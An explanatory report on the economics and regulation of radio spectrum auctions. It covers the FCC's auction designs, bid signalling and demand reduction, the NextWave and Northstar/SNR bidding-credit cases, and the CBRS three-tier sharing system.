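Bids passed $100 million in the first round of the July 1994 auction, far more than most people had expected, according to Bazelon and colleagues. The broadband personal communications services (PCS) auction that followed offered licenses for a new generation of mobile telephones. It ran for 112 rounds and raised $7.0 billion for 99 licenses. The total was about $7.7 billion including three more licenses that the FCC had promised to pioneering companies outside the auction.

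| Sale | What the government sold | Total bids |
|---|---|---|
| US paging licenses, July 1994 | 10 licenses | $617 million |
| US broadband PCS, December 1994–March 1995 | 99 licenses | $7.0 billion |
| UK 3G, March–April 2000 | 5 licenses | £22.5 billion |
| Switzerland 3G, December 2000 | 4 licenses | 205 million Swiss francs |
| US AWS-3, November 2014–January 2015 | Mobile broadband licenses | Nearly $45 billion |
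| US incentive auction, 2016–17 | 70 MHz of former television spectrum | $19.8 billion |
| US C-band, 2020–21 | 280 MHz of former satellite spectrum | $81.1 billion |

The best early evidence that the design worked is that similar licenses sold for similar prices. *The FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton, 1997) found this in six auctions held up to May 1996, and also found that bidders assembled sensible groups of licenses. High bids were less reliable predictors of later service. For example, the paging licenses sold in 1994 never became profitable because mobile phones soon displaced pagers.

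Other countries copied the format. Britain used it to sell five national 3G licenses in March 2000, according to CEPA's *Spectrum auction note*. Thirteen companies entered, and the sale raised about £380 per resident. Switzerland sold its licenses that December for the equivalent of about £12 per resident. Investors had become gloomier about telecommunications by then. Mergers and withdrawals had also cut the Swiss field from nine companies to four, one for each license, shortly before bidding began, and the government had set a very low minimum price. When there are only as many serious bidders as licenses, the auctioneer can expect little more than the minimum price.

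The AWS-3 auction raised a great deal of money, but NERA's *The US AWS Auction the Traditional SMRA* called it a nightmare for smaller bidders and recommended clock-style pricing. In a clock auction, the FCC groups identical blocks in an area and announces a price. Each company states how many blocks it wants, and the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. A final stage determines which frequencies each winner gets. The FCC used this format for the C-band, where winners also had to pay satellite companies to vacate the frequencies.

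According to Umair Javed, a panelist in the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024), the 2023–25 lapse in the FCC's auction authority also led the United States to largely defer to other countries at a world radio conference on which bands to harmonize. The FCC resumed auctions in June 2026 by reoffering AWS-3 licenses, including those that bidders backed by Dish Network had given up after the 2015 sale. It has scheduled an auction of the upper C-band for April 27, 2027.

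### Buying back television channels

By the 2010s, most of the spectrum useful to mobile companies already had users. Television stations occupied frequencies that travel far and pass through walls, and many would have sold their rights. But a mobile company needs a continuous block, and any station inside it could have demanded an exorbitant price for leaving. Congress removed this power in 2012 by letting the FCC move a station that refused to sell to another channel, with its coverage guaranteed.

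The resulting incentive auction combined a sale to mobile companies with a reverse auction, in which the FCC offered stations falling prices to give up their rights. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) explains the procedure. Before each price cut, a computer checked whether the station could fit into the remaining channels alongside every station that had refused to sell. If the station fit, the FCC lowered the offer, and the station accepted or left the auction. If it did not, the FCC stopped lowering the offer and would buy the station out at that price.

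Suppose three neighboring stations would interfere with one another and only two channels remain. The first two stations to reject a falling offer keep the right to broadcast. No channel is left for the third, so the last offer it accepted becomes its price.

The checks covered nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations and about 2.6 million interference constraints. When a check ran out of time, the auction treated the station as impossible to fit, which protected viewers from interference but could make the FCC pay more.

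The FCC began with an ambitious target for the number of channels to clear and lowered it until mobile companies bid enough to cover the cost. Of the $19.8 billion they paid, $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. After other costs, the government kept more than $7 billion. The auction cleared 14 channels. The FCC sold 70 megahertz and opened another 14 megahertz to unlicensed devices.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later simulated the purchase of stations under different rules. Replacing the custom checking software with the best standard program could have raised costs by more than 20 percent. The FCC's method of starting with a high target and lowering it added between 4 and 50 percent to average costs, depending on the experiment. These results depend on simplified bidders who always answered honestly, whereas a company that owned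 several stations might have gained by keeping one out of the auction to raise the price of the others.

### Coded bids, demand reduction and overbidding

Bidders can communicate through their bids. Suppose two companies are competing for market 123, and one bids $500,123 for a license that its rival holds elsewhere. The last three digits identify the market where the rival must stop bidding to avoid further retaliation. A bidder can also retaliate without a code when the reason is obvious.

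Cramton and Schwartz searched for such messages in the broadband PCS auction of 1996–97. Only a small fraction of bidders used them often, but those bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it overall. Prices were about the same in markets with and without the messages, which suggests that the damage was indirect, perhaps because rivals learned to avoid aggressive bidders everywhere. In 1997 the FCC proposed a $650,000 fine for Mercury PCS over the trailing digits of its bids. The agency later made bidders choose from a short list of amounts, which left little room for codes.

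Limiting bidders to a list of set amounts would not have prevented Europe's best-known case of signalling through bids. In Germany's 1999 sale of ten mobile blocks, Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. The minimum raise was 10 percent, so the next valid bid on the cheaper blocks was almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil bid that price on those five blocks and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended.

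A bidder may also reduce its demand without communicating with anyone. Suppose two identical licenses have a minimum price of 10 each. Company A values each license at 100 and wants both, while company B wants one and values it at 70. If A bids for both, the price rises to 70 before B drops out, and A earns a profit of 60. If A bids for only one license from the start, both companies pay 10 and A earns 90. The government collects 20 instead of 140, and one license goes to a company that values it less. Reducing demand in this way can be legal. Regulators should suspect demand reduction or collusion when total demand falls to match supply early, at prices well below those of comparable sales. Higher minimum prices and more bidders limit the loss.

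Overbidding, by contrast, produces prices higher than comparable licenses support. In the C-block auction of 1996, which the FCC reserved for small businesses, winning bids averaged $1.35 per MHz-pop, against $0.51 for similar licenses a year earlier. Bazelon and colleagues report that winners had ten years to pay and owed only interest for the first six. Two bidders defaulted immediately, and others later ran into difficulty, including NextWave, the largest winner. Part of the price difference reflects the value of the cheap credit, but credit also attracts companies that can pay only if the market keeps rising. The next auction brought $0.33 per MHz-pop, though its licenses covered narrower blocks.

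### License prices, consumer prices and the supply of spectrum

The standard argument is that the amount a mobile company has paid for a license does not affect what it charges customers, although companies often warn that they will have to pass the cost on. If a higher price would increase its profits, the company would have reason to charge it even if the license had been free. The argument does not apply to annual fees based on revenue, which rise with every sale and so affect the price a company prefers to set.

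American experience supports the reply. In the late 1990s, PCS companies that had paid billions for licenses began competing with cellular companies that had received theirs free, and prices fell. The new competition explains much of the fall, so the fall does not prove that license costs have no effect. A large payment could also delay construction if lenders refuse to finance a company already deep in debt. But Sweden's 3G operators, which paid almost nothing for their licenses, also missed their deadlines.

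High license prices are a concern when they result from limited competition. A license is worth more when its holder faces less competition, so a government can raise more revenue by offering fewer licenses. Suppose that selling one monopoly license instead of two competing ones brings in an extra 30 but costs customers 60. The extra 30 is a transfer from customers to the government, which leaves a loss to society of 30. The extra revenue lets the government collect less in taxes, and Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) cite a consensus estimate that each dollar of tax avoided saves society about 33 cents in economic damage. That saving is worth 10, so society is still 20 worse off.

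Hazlett and Muñoz (2006), in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, object to calling the British sale a success and the Swiss one a fiasco because of how much money each raised. They compared 28 national mobile markets and estimated that the gains from giving operators more spectrum and keeping markets competitive generally exceeded the benefits of auction revenue. Countries that release more spectrum may also regulate better in other ways, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of supply. It also does not establish what other users lose when a government moves frequencies to mobile service.

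Hazlett and colleagues count $52.6 billion in receipts from American auctions through 2008 and estimate savings of about $17 billion, at 33 cents per dollar raised. But they argue that regulators held back mobile networks by releasing too little spectrum, which an auction cannot correct because it distributes only what the government offers. In *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design*, Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini (2012) add that the overwhelming consumer gains come from the services companies sell, and they recommend giving rivals fast access to plenty of spectrum.

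Minimum prices protect the seller when few bidders appear, but a minimum above what anyone will pay leaves spectrum idle. The handbook *Spectrum Auctions* therefore recommends setting them below market value.

Congress had restricted how far the FCC could weigh expected revenue, but Congress and the White House were under no such restriction, and by 1997 several plans to balance the federal budget relied on future auctions. The Clinton administration also proposed a fee on television broadcasters in case its forecast of auction receipts proved too high.

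## Caps, set-asides and bidding credits for smaller firms

A company may bid high for a license because it can serve customers well with it. If it already dominates the market, it may also bid high to keep the license from a competitor. Economists call the profit it protects this way "foreclosure value."

Suppose one company serves a town and expects to earn 100 over the life of a new license. If a newcomer buys the license, prices fall, and the established company earns 55 while the newcomer earns 30. The newcomer can therefore bid up to 30. The established company can bid up to 55, because winning would preserve the 45 of profit it would lose to competition, although using the spectrum would save it only 10 in network costs. The established company wins the auction, and its customers go on paying monopoly prices.

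The motive for foreclosure weakens when several companies would share the benefit. If three established companies would each lose 15 to the newcomer, each can justify a bid of only 25, and the newcomer wins. Each would also rather let one of the others pay. Foreclosure also costs more when an auction offers several licenses that would suit a newcomer.

Regulators can rarely prove foreclosure, or buying spectrum to keep it from rivals, because a company with many customers also has a real need for more spectrum. In 2013 the Justice Department still advised the FCC that the largest carriers might have this motive, and recommended rules to help smaller national carriers obtain low frequencies, which travel farther. The FCC has at various times limited how much spectrum one company can hold, reserved some licenses for smaller companies, and discounted smaller companies' bids.

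### The spectrum cap and its repeal

In 1994 the FCC adopted a spectrum cap that limited a company to 45 megahertz in any one area. About 180 megahertz was then available for mobile telephone service, so the cap left room for at least four competitors. An existing cellular company held 25 megahertz and could not buy one of the new 30-megahertz PCS licenses in its own territory.

A regulator writing such a rule has to decide which frequencies count and when to attribute one company's holdings to another. The FCC generally attributed a license to any company that owned 20 percent or more of the license holder. Such a threshold encourages investors to buy stakes just below it and gain influence through contracts.

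The FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, then ended it on January 1, 2003. It now reviews mergers and license purchases case by case. Since 2004 it has used a "screen", set at about one-third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area, to pick out deals that need closer study. The first screen was 70 megahertz. A company that exceeds the screen may still win approval, sometimes by agreeing to sell licenses in particular cities.

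Because the screen is a fraction of the spectrum the FCC counts as suitable, companies argue about what should count. If the FCC counts 600 megahertz, the threshold is 200. Counting another 60 megahertz raises it to 220, even if a single competitor holds all the added spectrum. In 2014 the FCC began counting much more of the 2.5 gigahertz band, most of which Sprint controlled, and this raised the threshold for Sprint's larger rivals as well.

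Six companies ran national mobile networks when the cap ended: AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and later took the AT&T name, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011 but gave up when the government opposed the deal. T-Mobile merged with Sprint in 2020, and the government approved the merger partly because DISH Network, a satellite television company, had agreed to build a replacement fourth network. But DISH's parent, EchoStar, later arranged to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX, and the FCC approved the sales in May 2026. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) identified only AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon as nationwide providers.

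Critics of the repeal note that Cingular and AT&T Wireless together held more than 55 megahertz in many cities, so the old rule would have blocked the merger there or forced large sales. They also cite the 2008 auction of former television frequencies, in which Verizon and AT&T accounted for more than 80 percent of the money bid. A fixed limit would have stopped some of these purchases without requiring the FCC to predict their effects. Under the screen, a company can offer promises in exchange for approval, and such bargains can turn out badly, as the one for a fourth network did.

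Defenders of the repeal reply that mobile networks need scale. A carrier can increase capacity by adding spectrum or by building more antenna sites, so a company with twice the spectrum can carry the same traffic with roughly half the sites. Newer technology also uses wider channels. A full-width channel in a fourth-generation network takes 20 megahertz in each direction, which together use almost all of the old cap, and fifth-generation networks often use channels of 100 megahertz. The official US price index for wireless service fell by more than a quarter between 2003 and 2019, while the networks became much faster.

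The argument about technology is a good reason to raise the 45-megahertz cap, but a weaker reason to have no cap. The FCC could have kept the cap at one-quarter of the available spectrum, so that the limit in megahertz rose as it released new bands. A cap on AI computing capacity would need similar adjustment as chips improved. The fall in prices does not settle whether a cap was needed, since four national carriers were competing for most of that period and a notable drop came in 2017, during a contest over unlimited data plans. The repeal also does not explain every merger. Sprint and Nextel could probably have merged under the old cap in most places, because the FCC counted at most 10 megahertz of the type of spectrum that Nextel used.

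### NextWave and the C block

A set-aside reserves licenses for one class of bidders, so a larger company cannot buy them at any price. The FCC used one in the C-block auction of 1996, which offered 30 megahertz in each of 493 local markets. Only companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million could take part. The FCC had planned extra help for firms owned by women and minorities, but after a 1995 Supreme Court ruling made racial preferences harder to defend, it gave all small businesses the same terms.

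One of these terms was a bidding credit, a 25 percent discount on a winning bid. The Federal Register (1997) records that every bidder in the C block qualified as a small business, so the credit gave none of them an advantage over the others. If each bidder is willing to pay $75 million, each can bid $100 million with the credit, and the winner still pays $75 million.

Credit from the government had a larger effect. Winners paid 10 percent of the price at the start and, as the last section described, owed only interest on the rest for six years. A company that could abandon a license after making the deposit had reason to bid more than the license was worth. Suppose that a license has an equal chance of being worth $150 million or $50 million, so that its expected value is $100 million. A bidder that must pay in full breaks even at $100 million. If it can pay 10 percent and walk away when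 the value turns out to be low, it can bid about $136 million:

- If the license is worth $150 million, the company pays the full $136 million and gains about $14 million.
- If the license is worth $50 million, the company abandons it and loses its deposit, about $14 million.

This leaves out interest and any attempt by the government to collect the debt, but it shows why easy credit attracted such high bids.

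NextWave, founded in 1995 by a former Qualcomm executive, won 63 C-block licenses for about $4.7 billion and paid a deposit of about $474 million. Larger companies could invest in a bidder like NextWave without disqualifying it if the qualifying owners kept control. License values then fell, and several C-block winners asked for easier terms. On March 31, 1997, the FCC suspended their payments.

The FCC later gave each company four options. A company could resume payments, return part of the spectrum under a license along with part of the debt (disaggregation), return the license and have the debt forgiven (amnesty), or pay off the licenses it wanted to keep (prepayment). The FCC (1997) described this relief as fair to license holders, losing bidders and the public. The losing bidders had the best reason to object, since some had dropped out at prices they could have paid.

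In October 1997 the FCC also asked Congress to clarify that companies could not use bankruptcy to keep licenses they had not paid for (Gregson, 1997, *FCC Asks Congress for New Auction Legislation and Procedures*). Congress had not done so by June 1998, when NextWave filed for bankruptcy and argued that it should owe much less because the licenses had lost most of their value before it received them. The bankruptcy court agreed, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision.

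The FCC then declared that the licenses had canceled automatically when NextWave missed a payment. It auctioned the spectrum again in a sale that ended in January 2001, with bids of almost $16 billion for NextWave's share. But in June the appeals court in Washington ruled the cancellation illegal, so the FCC could not deliver the licenses to the new buyers.

The Supreme Court upheld that ruling by eight votes to one in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003). The Bankruptcy Code bars a government agency from revoking a license solely because a bankrupt company has failed to pay a debt that the bankruptcy court could cancel. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for revoking the licenses, to keep the auction system honest. The Court held that this reason did not matter because the missed payment had triggered the revocation. An agency that finances a license therefore becomes a creditor, and may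 lose the power to take the license back if the holder goes bankrupt.

NextWave sold some of its licenses to Cingular and Verizon in 2004 and 2005 and returned others to the FCC, which auctioned them in early 2005. Most of the spectrum had gone unused for eight or nine years after the original auction. This delay resulted not just from the set-aside but also from the FCC granting licenses before it received full payment. The FCC could have reserved the same licenses for small companies and demanded full payment first.

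According to Gregson, the FCC reported to Congress that 484 of the 608 companies that had won licenses by 1997 were small businesses or other favored bidders, which it calls designated entities. The figure was accurate, but the FCC counted NextWave as a success.

### Set-asides in Canada

Canada reserved 40 of the 90 megahertz in the main band of its 2008 auction for companies with less than 10 percent of national wireless revenue. Winners had to pay in full soon after the auction and could not transfer the reserved spectrum to a large carrier for five years.

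Several newcomers started service, but the independent ones struggled. Mobilicity sought creditor protection in 2013. The government refused to let Telus, one of the three national carriers, take it over, and Rogers, another of the three, bought it in 2015. Wind had more customers, but the cable company Shaw bought it in 2016 and sold it to Vidéotron in 2023. Shaw had also bought reserved licenses in 2008 but never launched a mobile service on them. Rogers acquired these licenses in 2015, after the transfer ban ended, and passed some of the spectrum to Wind.

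Vidéotron, which gained access to spectrum through a set-aside, has lasted. It was already a large cable company in Quebec, with a network, a brand and customers to whom it could sell mobile service, so it did not depend on the license for its survival. The FCC's later set-aside also helped an established company. In the 2016–17 incentive auction, the FCC reserved up to 30 megahertz in each area mainly for companies that held little low-frequency spectrum there. T-Mobile was the largest buyer, bidding about $8 billion, and used the frequencies to extend its coverage.

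For its 2023 auction of the 3800 megahertz band, Canada replaced the set-aside with a cap of 100 megahertz on what one company could hold across that band and the neighboring one. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, used the auction to test a different policy, lower prices for companies that promise to build faster. They estimated how much five bidders valued different groups of licenses. They assumed that in every round each company asked for the group that would bring it the most profit at current prices, and chose the lowest values consistent with its bids. In their simulation, four of the five companies won exactly the same licenses as in the real auction, and revenue was within 6 percent of the actual total.

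The researchers then offered each license in three versions, with a low, medium or high building commitment. The high commitment required a company to reach the coverage Canada normally demands after 20 years in only five. All three versions drew on the same supply. If companies wanted two low-commitment and two high-commitment licenses but only three were available, the low-commitment price would rise while the high-commitment price stayed the same. Some bidders would then switch to the cheaper, high-commitment license.

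About one-fifth of the licenses in the simulation carried medium or high commitments, and an estimated 3.3 million more people would gain coverage within five years. Revenue fell by about C$234 million, or 16 percent, from C$1.46 billion to an average of C$1.23 billion, while companies spent an average of C$152 million more on construction. The lost revenue therefore exceeded the added construction cost, although the study's introduction states the reverse. The government lost about C$70 in revenue for each additional person covered. The coverage estimate is probably rough, because it is identical under four sets of cost assumptions even though the mix of licenses changes.

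These discounts would do little for small companies. Telus could meet its heavier commitments at no extra cost because it already had enough towers. Bragg, a regional cable company, bought only low-commitment licenses because it could not afford the others. A regulator that rewards fast construction may therefore need a separate measure to protect new competitors.

### How a 25 percent bidding credit works

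Outside a set-aside, a bidding credit lets a small company compete against larger ones at a discount. With a 25 percent credit, it pays $75 for every $100 it bids, so a company willing to pay $80 can bid up to about $107 ($80 divided by 0.75).

| Large company's value | Small company's value | Without a credit | With a 25% credit for the small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | Large company wins and pays about 80 | Small company wins at about 90 and pays 67.5 |
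| 120 | 80 | Large company wins and pays about 80 | Large company wins and pays about 107 |

When the two values are close, the credit shifts the license to the company that values it slightly less, and the government loses 12.5. When the large company values the license much more, it still wins, but the stronger competition makes it pay 27 more. A credit can therefore raise or lower total revenue, depending on how often each case occurs.

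Supporters say bidding credits help small bidders compete and slow the concentration of spectrum in a few companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025). Opponents worry about lower proceeds and delay. Both sides assume the company receiving the discount is in fact small, but a large company can save a great deal by financing a small one that qualifies.

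### Northstar and SNR

Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless appeared just before the AWS-3 auction of 2014–15. Both certified average annual revenue of no more than $15 million, the limit for a 25 percent bidding credit. They won 702 of the 1,611 licenses sold, with gross bids of more than $13.3 billion. The credits would have saved them about $3.3 billion.

Almost all of Northstar's and SNR's money came from DISH, which was also bidding through its own subsidiary. A rival alleged that Northstar and SNR sometimes bid on the same license in the same round to create a false appearance of competition. Eight bidders asked the FCC to deny the two companies their bidding credits.

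The FCC had to decide whether DISH had de facto control of the two companies, meaning control in practice regardless of formal voting rights. To judge this, the FCC considers who uses the facilities, runs daily operations, makes policy, hires staff, pays the bills and receives the profits. DISH had supplied about 98 percent of the money for the winning bids and held 85 percent of the equity in each company. It also had contracts to manage the construction and operation of their networks. In August 2015 the FCC attributed DISH's revenue to both companies and denied them the bidding credits. Regulators had faced the same problem with sham owners in broadcast hearings.

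Northstar and SNR could have kept all 702 licenses by paying the full price. Instead, they paid about $9.8 billion for some 500 and defaulted on the 197 they could not afford without the credits, leaving those with the FCC. The defaulted licenses included ones in New York, Chicago and Boston. The FCC ordered interim penalties of 15 percent of the abandoned bids, or $516 million. The two companies thus spent about $10.3 billion, close to the $10 billion they had expected to pay for all 702.

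The companies also went to court. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington found the denial reasonable but ordered the FCC to give them a chance to correct the problem. They rewrote their agreements with DISH, and in 2020 the FCC found that DISH still had control. The court upheld that decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. By then the FCC's auction authority had lapsed, so it could not resell the licenses until Congress gave it specific permission in December 2024.

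The new auction closed on June 23, 2026, after 72 rounds. It offered 200 licenses, of which 197 covered spectrum from the Northstar and SNR defaults, according to the FCC's *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025). The other three had gone unsold in 2015. Telecompetitor's *FCC Announces Winners of Its Recent Spectrum Auction* gives the results by company:

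| Winner | Licenses | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 82 | $3.16 billion |
| T-Mobile | 102 | $278 million |
| AT&T | 10 | $121 million |
| Four others, including SpaceX | 6 | $12 million |

The three national carriers won 194 of the 200 licenses and paid more than 99 percent of the money. Bidding credits totaled only $541,250, according to the FCC's *Auction 113* data. On August 26, 2026, more than eleven years after the first auction, the FCC announced that it had granted 199 of the licenses (*Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses*, 2026).

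A bidder that defaults or withdraws a bid must cover any shortfall when the FCC resells the license. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Agrees to Drop Suit over AWS-3 Auction* (2026), a May 2026 settlement required EchoStar to pay more if the auction raised less than $2.9 billion. The auction raised $3.57 billion, and in July the FCC (2026) set the further payment at zero. This comparison ignores inflation. Northstar and SNR had abandoned bids of about $3.4 billion in 2015, and consumer prices rose by more than a third before the resale, so the government received considerably less than those bids in real terms. The penalty also did not compensate the public for the spectrum going unused.

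In 2015, soon after the first auction, the FCC banned most joint bidding agreements and stopped applicants under common control from bidding separately. It also capped each small business's total discount at an amount it sets for each auction, which must be at least $25 million. With a $25 million cap, a 25 percent credit stops growing once a company's bids reach $100 million. The cap gives a large company much less to gain from a shell bidder, but it also reduces the help for a real small business that wants a big regional network. The FCC raised the revenue thresholds at the same time, so more companies qualify.

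As evidence that the new rules work, the FCC reports that small businesses and rural providers made up 46 to 79 percent of winning bidders in each of the next eight auctions. That percentage counts a company that wins one rural license the same as one that wins hundreds of city licenses. In the C-band auction of 2020–21, 11 of the 21 winners claimed credits, but the three national carriers accounted for about 96 percent of the money bid.

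## Sharing one band among users with different priority

Caps and bidding credits affect which company gets an exclusive license, but everyone else still has to stay off its frequencies. In 2015 the FCC tried an alternative, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which lets commercial users work around Navy radars between 3550 and 3700 megahertz. The radars operate mostly near the coasts. Moving them would have been slow and expensive, and they leave the band unused much of the time on any given stretch of coast. The FCC acted partly on advice from President Obama's council of science advisers, according to a Recon Analytics report for the mobile carriers' trade association, CTIA.

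### Incumbents, license holders and general users

The eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) gives the rules for each tier.

| Tier | Who is in it | How they get access | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Military radars and some satellite ground stations | Existing rights | From all commercial users |
| Priority access | Holders of Priority Access Licenses | A license, sold at auction if applicants compete for it | From general users and other license holders |
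| General access | Anyone eligible who has an approved radio | Registration of each radio | None |

General users need no individual license and pay the government nothing for the spectrum, though the company that coordinates their radios may charge a fee. They can use any part of the band that the higher tiers leave free. Priority licenses cover at most 70 megahertz in any county, so license holders can never claim the other 80.

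General users can also use priority channels that are idle. A license holder's protection covers only the area around its working radios. If a company buys a license for a county but installs radios only in the largest town, general users elsewhere in the county may use the channel until the company installs radios there. If one of the company's radios loses contact with the coordinating system for seven days, the protection around it lapses.

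A holder that builds nothing therefore doesn't keep others out of the band. A holder could still block others by switching on radios that carry little traffic, because the rules protect any radio that has registered and received permission to transmit, however little it sends.

### From registration to withdrawal

Software called a spectrum access system determines which commercial radios may transmit. Private companies run these systems with the FCC's approval, and they exchange records every night so that each can account for the radios its competitors manage.

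Suppose a port near the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, joins the general tier to connect its cranes. A professional installs an outdoor radio and registers it with an access system, giving its position to within 50 meters, its antenna height and its serial number. The radio requests a channel. The system estimates how much interference the new radio would add at satellite stations and in the protected areas of license holders. It also checks whether coastal sensors have detected a radar. If there is room, it grants the port a channel, such as 3620 to 3640 megahertz, and sets a maximum power. The radio must check in every few minutes and stop transmitting if it cannot renew its permission.

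When a ship offshore switches on its radar, a sensor detects the signal and alerts the access system. The system must confirm within 300 seconds that the affected radios have stopped or moved to a free channel. Each radio has 60 seconds to carry out an instruction.

The system uses a standardized algorithm that can suspend some radios in the area and leave the rest on, as Souryal and Nguyen explain in *Effect of Federal Incumbent Activity on CBRS Commercial Service*. Suppose the radar can tolerate 10 units of interference and five radios contribute 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, a total of 16. Suspending the largest contributor reduces the total to 10, so the other four can continue. A powerful radio on a coastal tower is therefore likely to be suspended before a small one inside a warehouse. Priority license holders also have to yield to the radar.

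### License terms

Each Priority Access License covers 10 megahertz in one county for ten years and is renewable. The FCC issues up to seven per county, and one company may hold no more than four. By the end of the first term, the holder must provide "substantial service" or lose the license. A mobile network can meet this test by covering half of the county's population.

The FCC originally planned three-year licenses for census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people. According to the FCC, CTIA and T-Mobile asked it to reconsider in 2017, and it adopted the present terms in 2018. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Releases Highly Anticipated 3.5 GHz Order* lists seven reasons for the larger areas, starting with the technical difficulties tract licenses would cause for mobile 5G. The country has more than 70,000 tracts, so seven licenses in each would have meant about half a million licenses. A mobile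 network would also have had to control its signal at the border of every tract where it had no license.

The change made licenses less suitable for small users. A factory owner in Los Angeles who wants priority access at one site has to bid for a license covering a county of about 10 million people, lease part of someone else's license, or settle for the general tier.

### The 2020 auction

The FCC offered 22,631 licenses in July 2020, the most it had ever put into one auction, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC sets rules for CBRS PALs auction*. By late August, 228 bidders had won 20,625 of them, or 91 percent, with bids totaling $4.59 billion. Verizon spent the most, paying $1.89 billion for 557 licenses, and DISH won the most licenses, 5,492 for $913 million. Other winners included cable companies, electric utilities and the tractor maker John Deere.

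The average price in the CBRS auction was about 22 cents per MHz-pop. The C-band auction, which began less than four months later, averaged about 94 cents, not counting the winners' payments to satellite companies. Mobile carriers had good reasons to bid less for CBRS: its power limits are low, radars can interrupt service, and no company could buy more than 40 megahertz in a county.

The free tier also held prices down. A company that lost the auction could still use at least 80 megahertz without a license, so it had reason to bid only the extra value of priority over free access. The auction total therefore leaves out the value of the free tier to its users. ICLE's *The Invisible Infrastructure* makes a similar point about Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, whose benefits are spread across too many people for any auction bid to reflect.

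### Measured use

NTIA's engineers wrote a script that the access system operators ran on their own records, which gave NTIA totals without revealing where each customer's base stations were. NTIA's *New First-of-Its-Kind Report Provides Analysis of Early CBRS Deployment Data* found that the number of active base stations grew by 121 percent in the 21 months to January 2023, or about 12 percent a quarter. More than 95 percent were outdoors.

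Four out of five radios used only the general tier, and two-thirds of the rest, which had priority access, also used general channels. About 93 percent of all radios therefore used the general tier at least some of the time. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the figure was 96.3 percent by July 2026, slightly higher than a government survey had found two years earlier. The new figure comes from a single coordinator's data, so it may not represent the whole band.

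These studies count radios, not traffic, so a radio that connects one farmhouse counts as much as one that serves a crowded stadium. The general tier's large share of radios therefore does not mean that license holders make little use of their channels, because a few of their radios could carry heavy traffic.

### The dispute over low power

Mobile carriers argue that CBRS wastes frequencies well suited to their networks. An outdoor CBRS radio may transmit with an effective power of 50 watts per 10 megahertz, while a C-band station in a city may use 16,400 watts, about 330 times as much. In built-up areas, signal strength falls roughly with the fourth power of distance, so 330 times the power reaches about 4.3 times as far and covers about 18 times the area. The practical gain is smaller because the phone's weaker signal must also reach the station. A carrier would still need many more sites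 to cover a city with CBRS than with C-band.

Carriers can also point to the auction revenue the government gave up. At the C-band price, 150 megahertz would have raised about $43 billion. That figure overstates the loss, because carriers would probably have paid less per megahertz if so much more spectrum had been for sale. The government would also have had to move the radars first or sell licenses that required carriers to avoid interfering with them.

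Defenders of CBRS reply that low power lets more organizations use the same channel. By the arithmetic above, one high-power station can occupy a channel across an area where about 18 low-power stations could each serve a different user. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band* makes this argument and adds that users do not interfere with one another. That second claim is too strong, because general users have no protection from each other under the rules and are expected to resolve interference among themselves.

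The best evidence for the defenders comes from private networks, which serve a single organization such as a factory or an airport. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) cites an industry report that found 75 percent of the country's 1,580 private 5G networks use CBRS and counted more than 442,000 CBRS radios in all. BMW and John Deere run private networks in the band. Few of these organizations would have bought a regional mobile license to cover one site. But groups that want to keep the CBRS rules commissioned the report, and about 1,200 private networks is a small number for a nationwide band.

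The cable industry's association, NCTA (2023), compared the number of CBRS radios with the number of cell sites. This comparison favors CBRS, since a typical cell site covers a much larger area. Cable companies have their own reasons to defend the band. ITIF's *Sharing Without Daring* (2024) explains that companies tend to favor rules that suit their business. Carriers that sell reliable service over wide areas prefer exclusive licenses, while cable companies and builders of private networks prefer sharing.

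### Proposals to raise power or sell the band

In 2024 the FCC opened a rulemaking on CBRS that covered, among other issues, whether to allow higher power. Most CBRS users opposed an increase, according to the Open Technology Institute (2024), which campaigns for shared spectrum. That October, AT&T proposed moving CBRS to lower frequencies so that the FCC could auction the current band for full-power use.

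Congress added to the pressure on CBRS in July 2025, when it told the FCC to auction 800 megahertz of spectrum and did not exempt the band, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). The FCC started with the upper C-band, where it decided on July 22, 2026 to make 160 megahertz available for auction, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026) reports. It still has to find the other 640 megahertz. As of October 2026, the FCC had neither raised the CBRS power limits nor ordered a sale of the band, but users still feared both.

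Higher power would also make sharing with the military harder, because radios farther inland could then disturb a radar. In 2024, officials and the industry reduced interruptions by making the interference calculations more realistic. New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* explains that the new calculations allow for buildings and foliage and no longer assume every radio always transmits at full power.

### Conditions for tiered sharing

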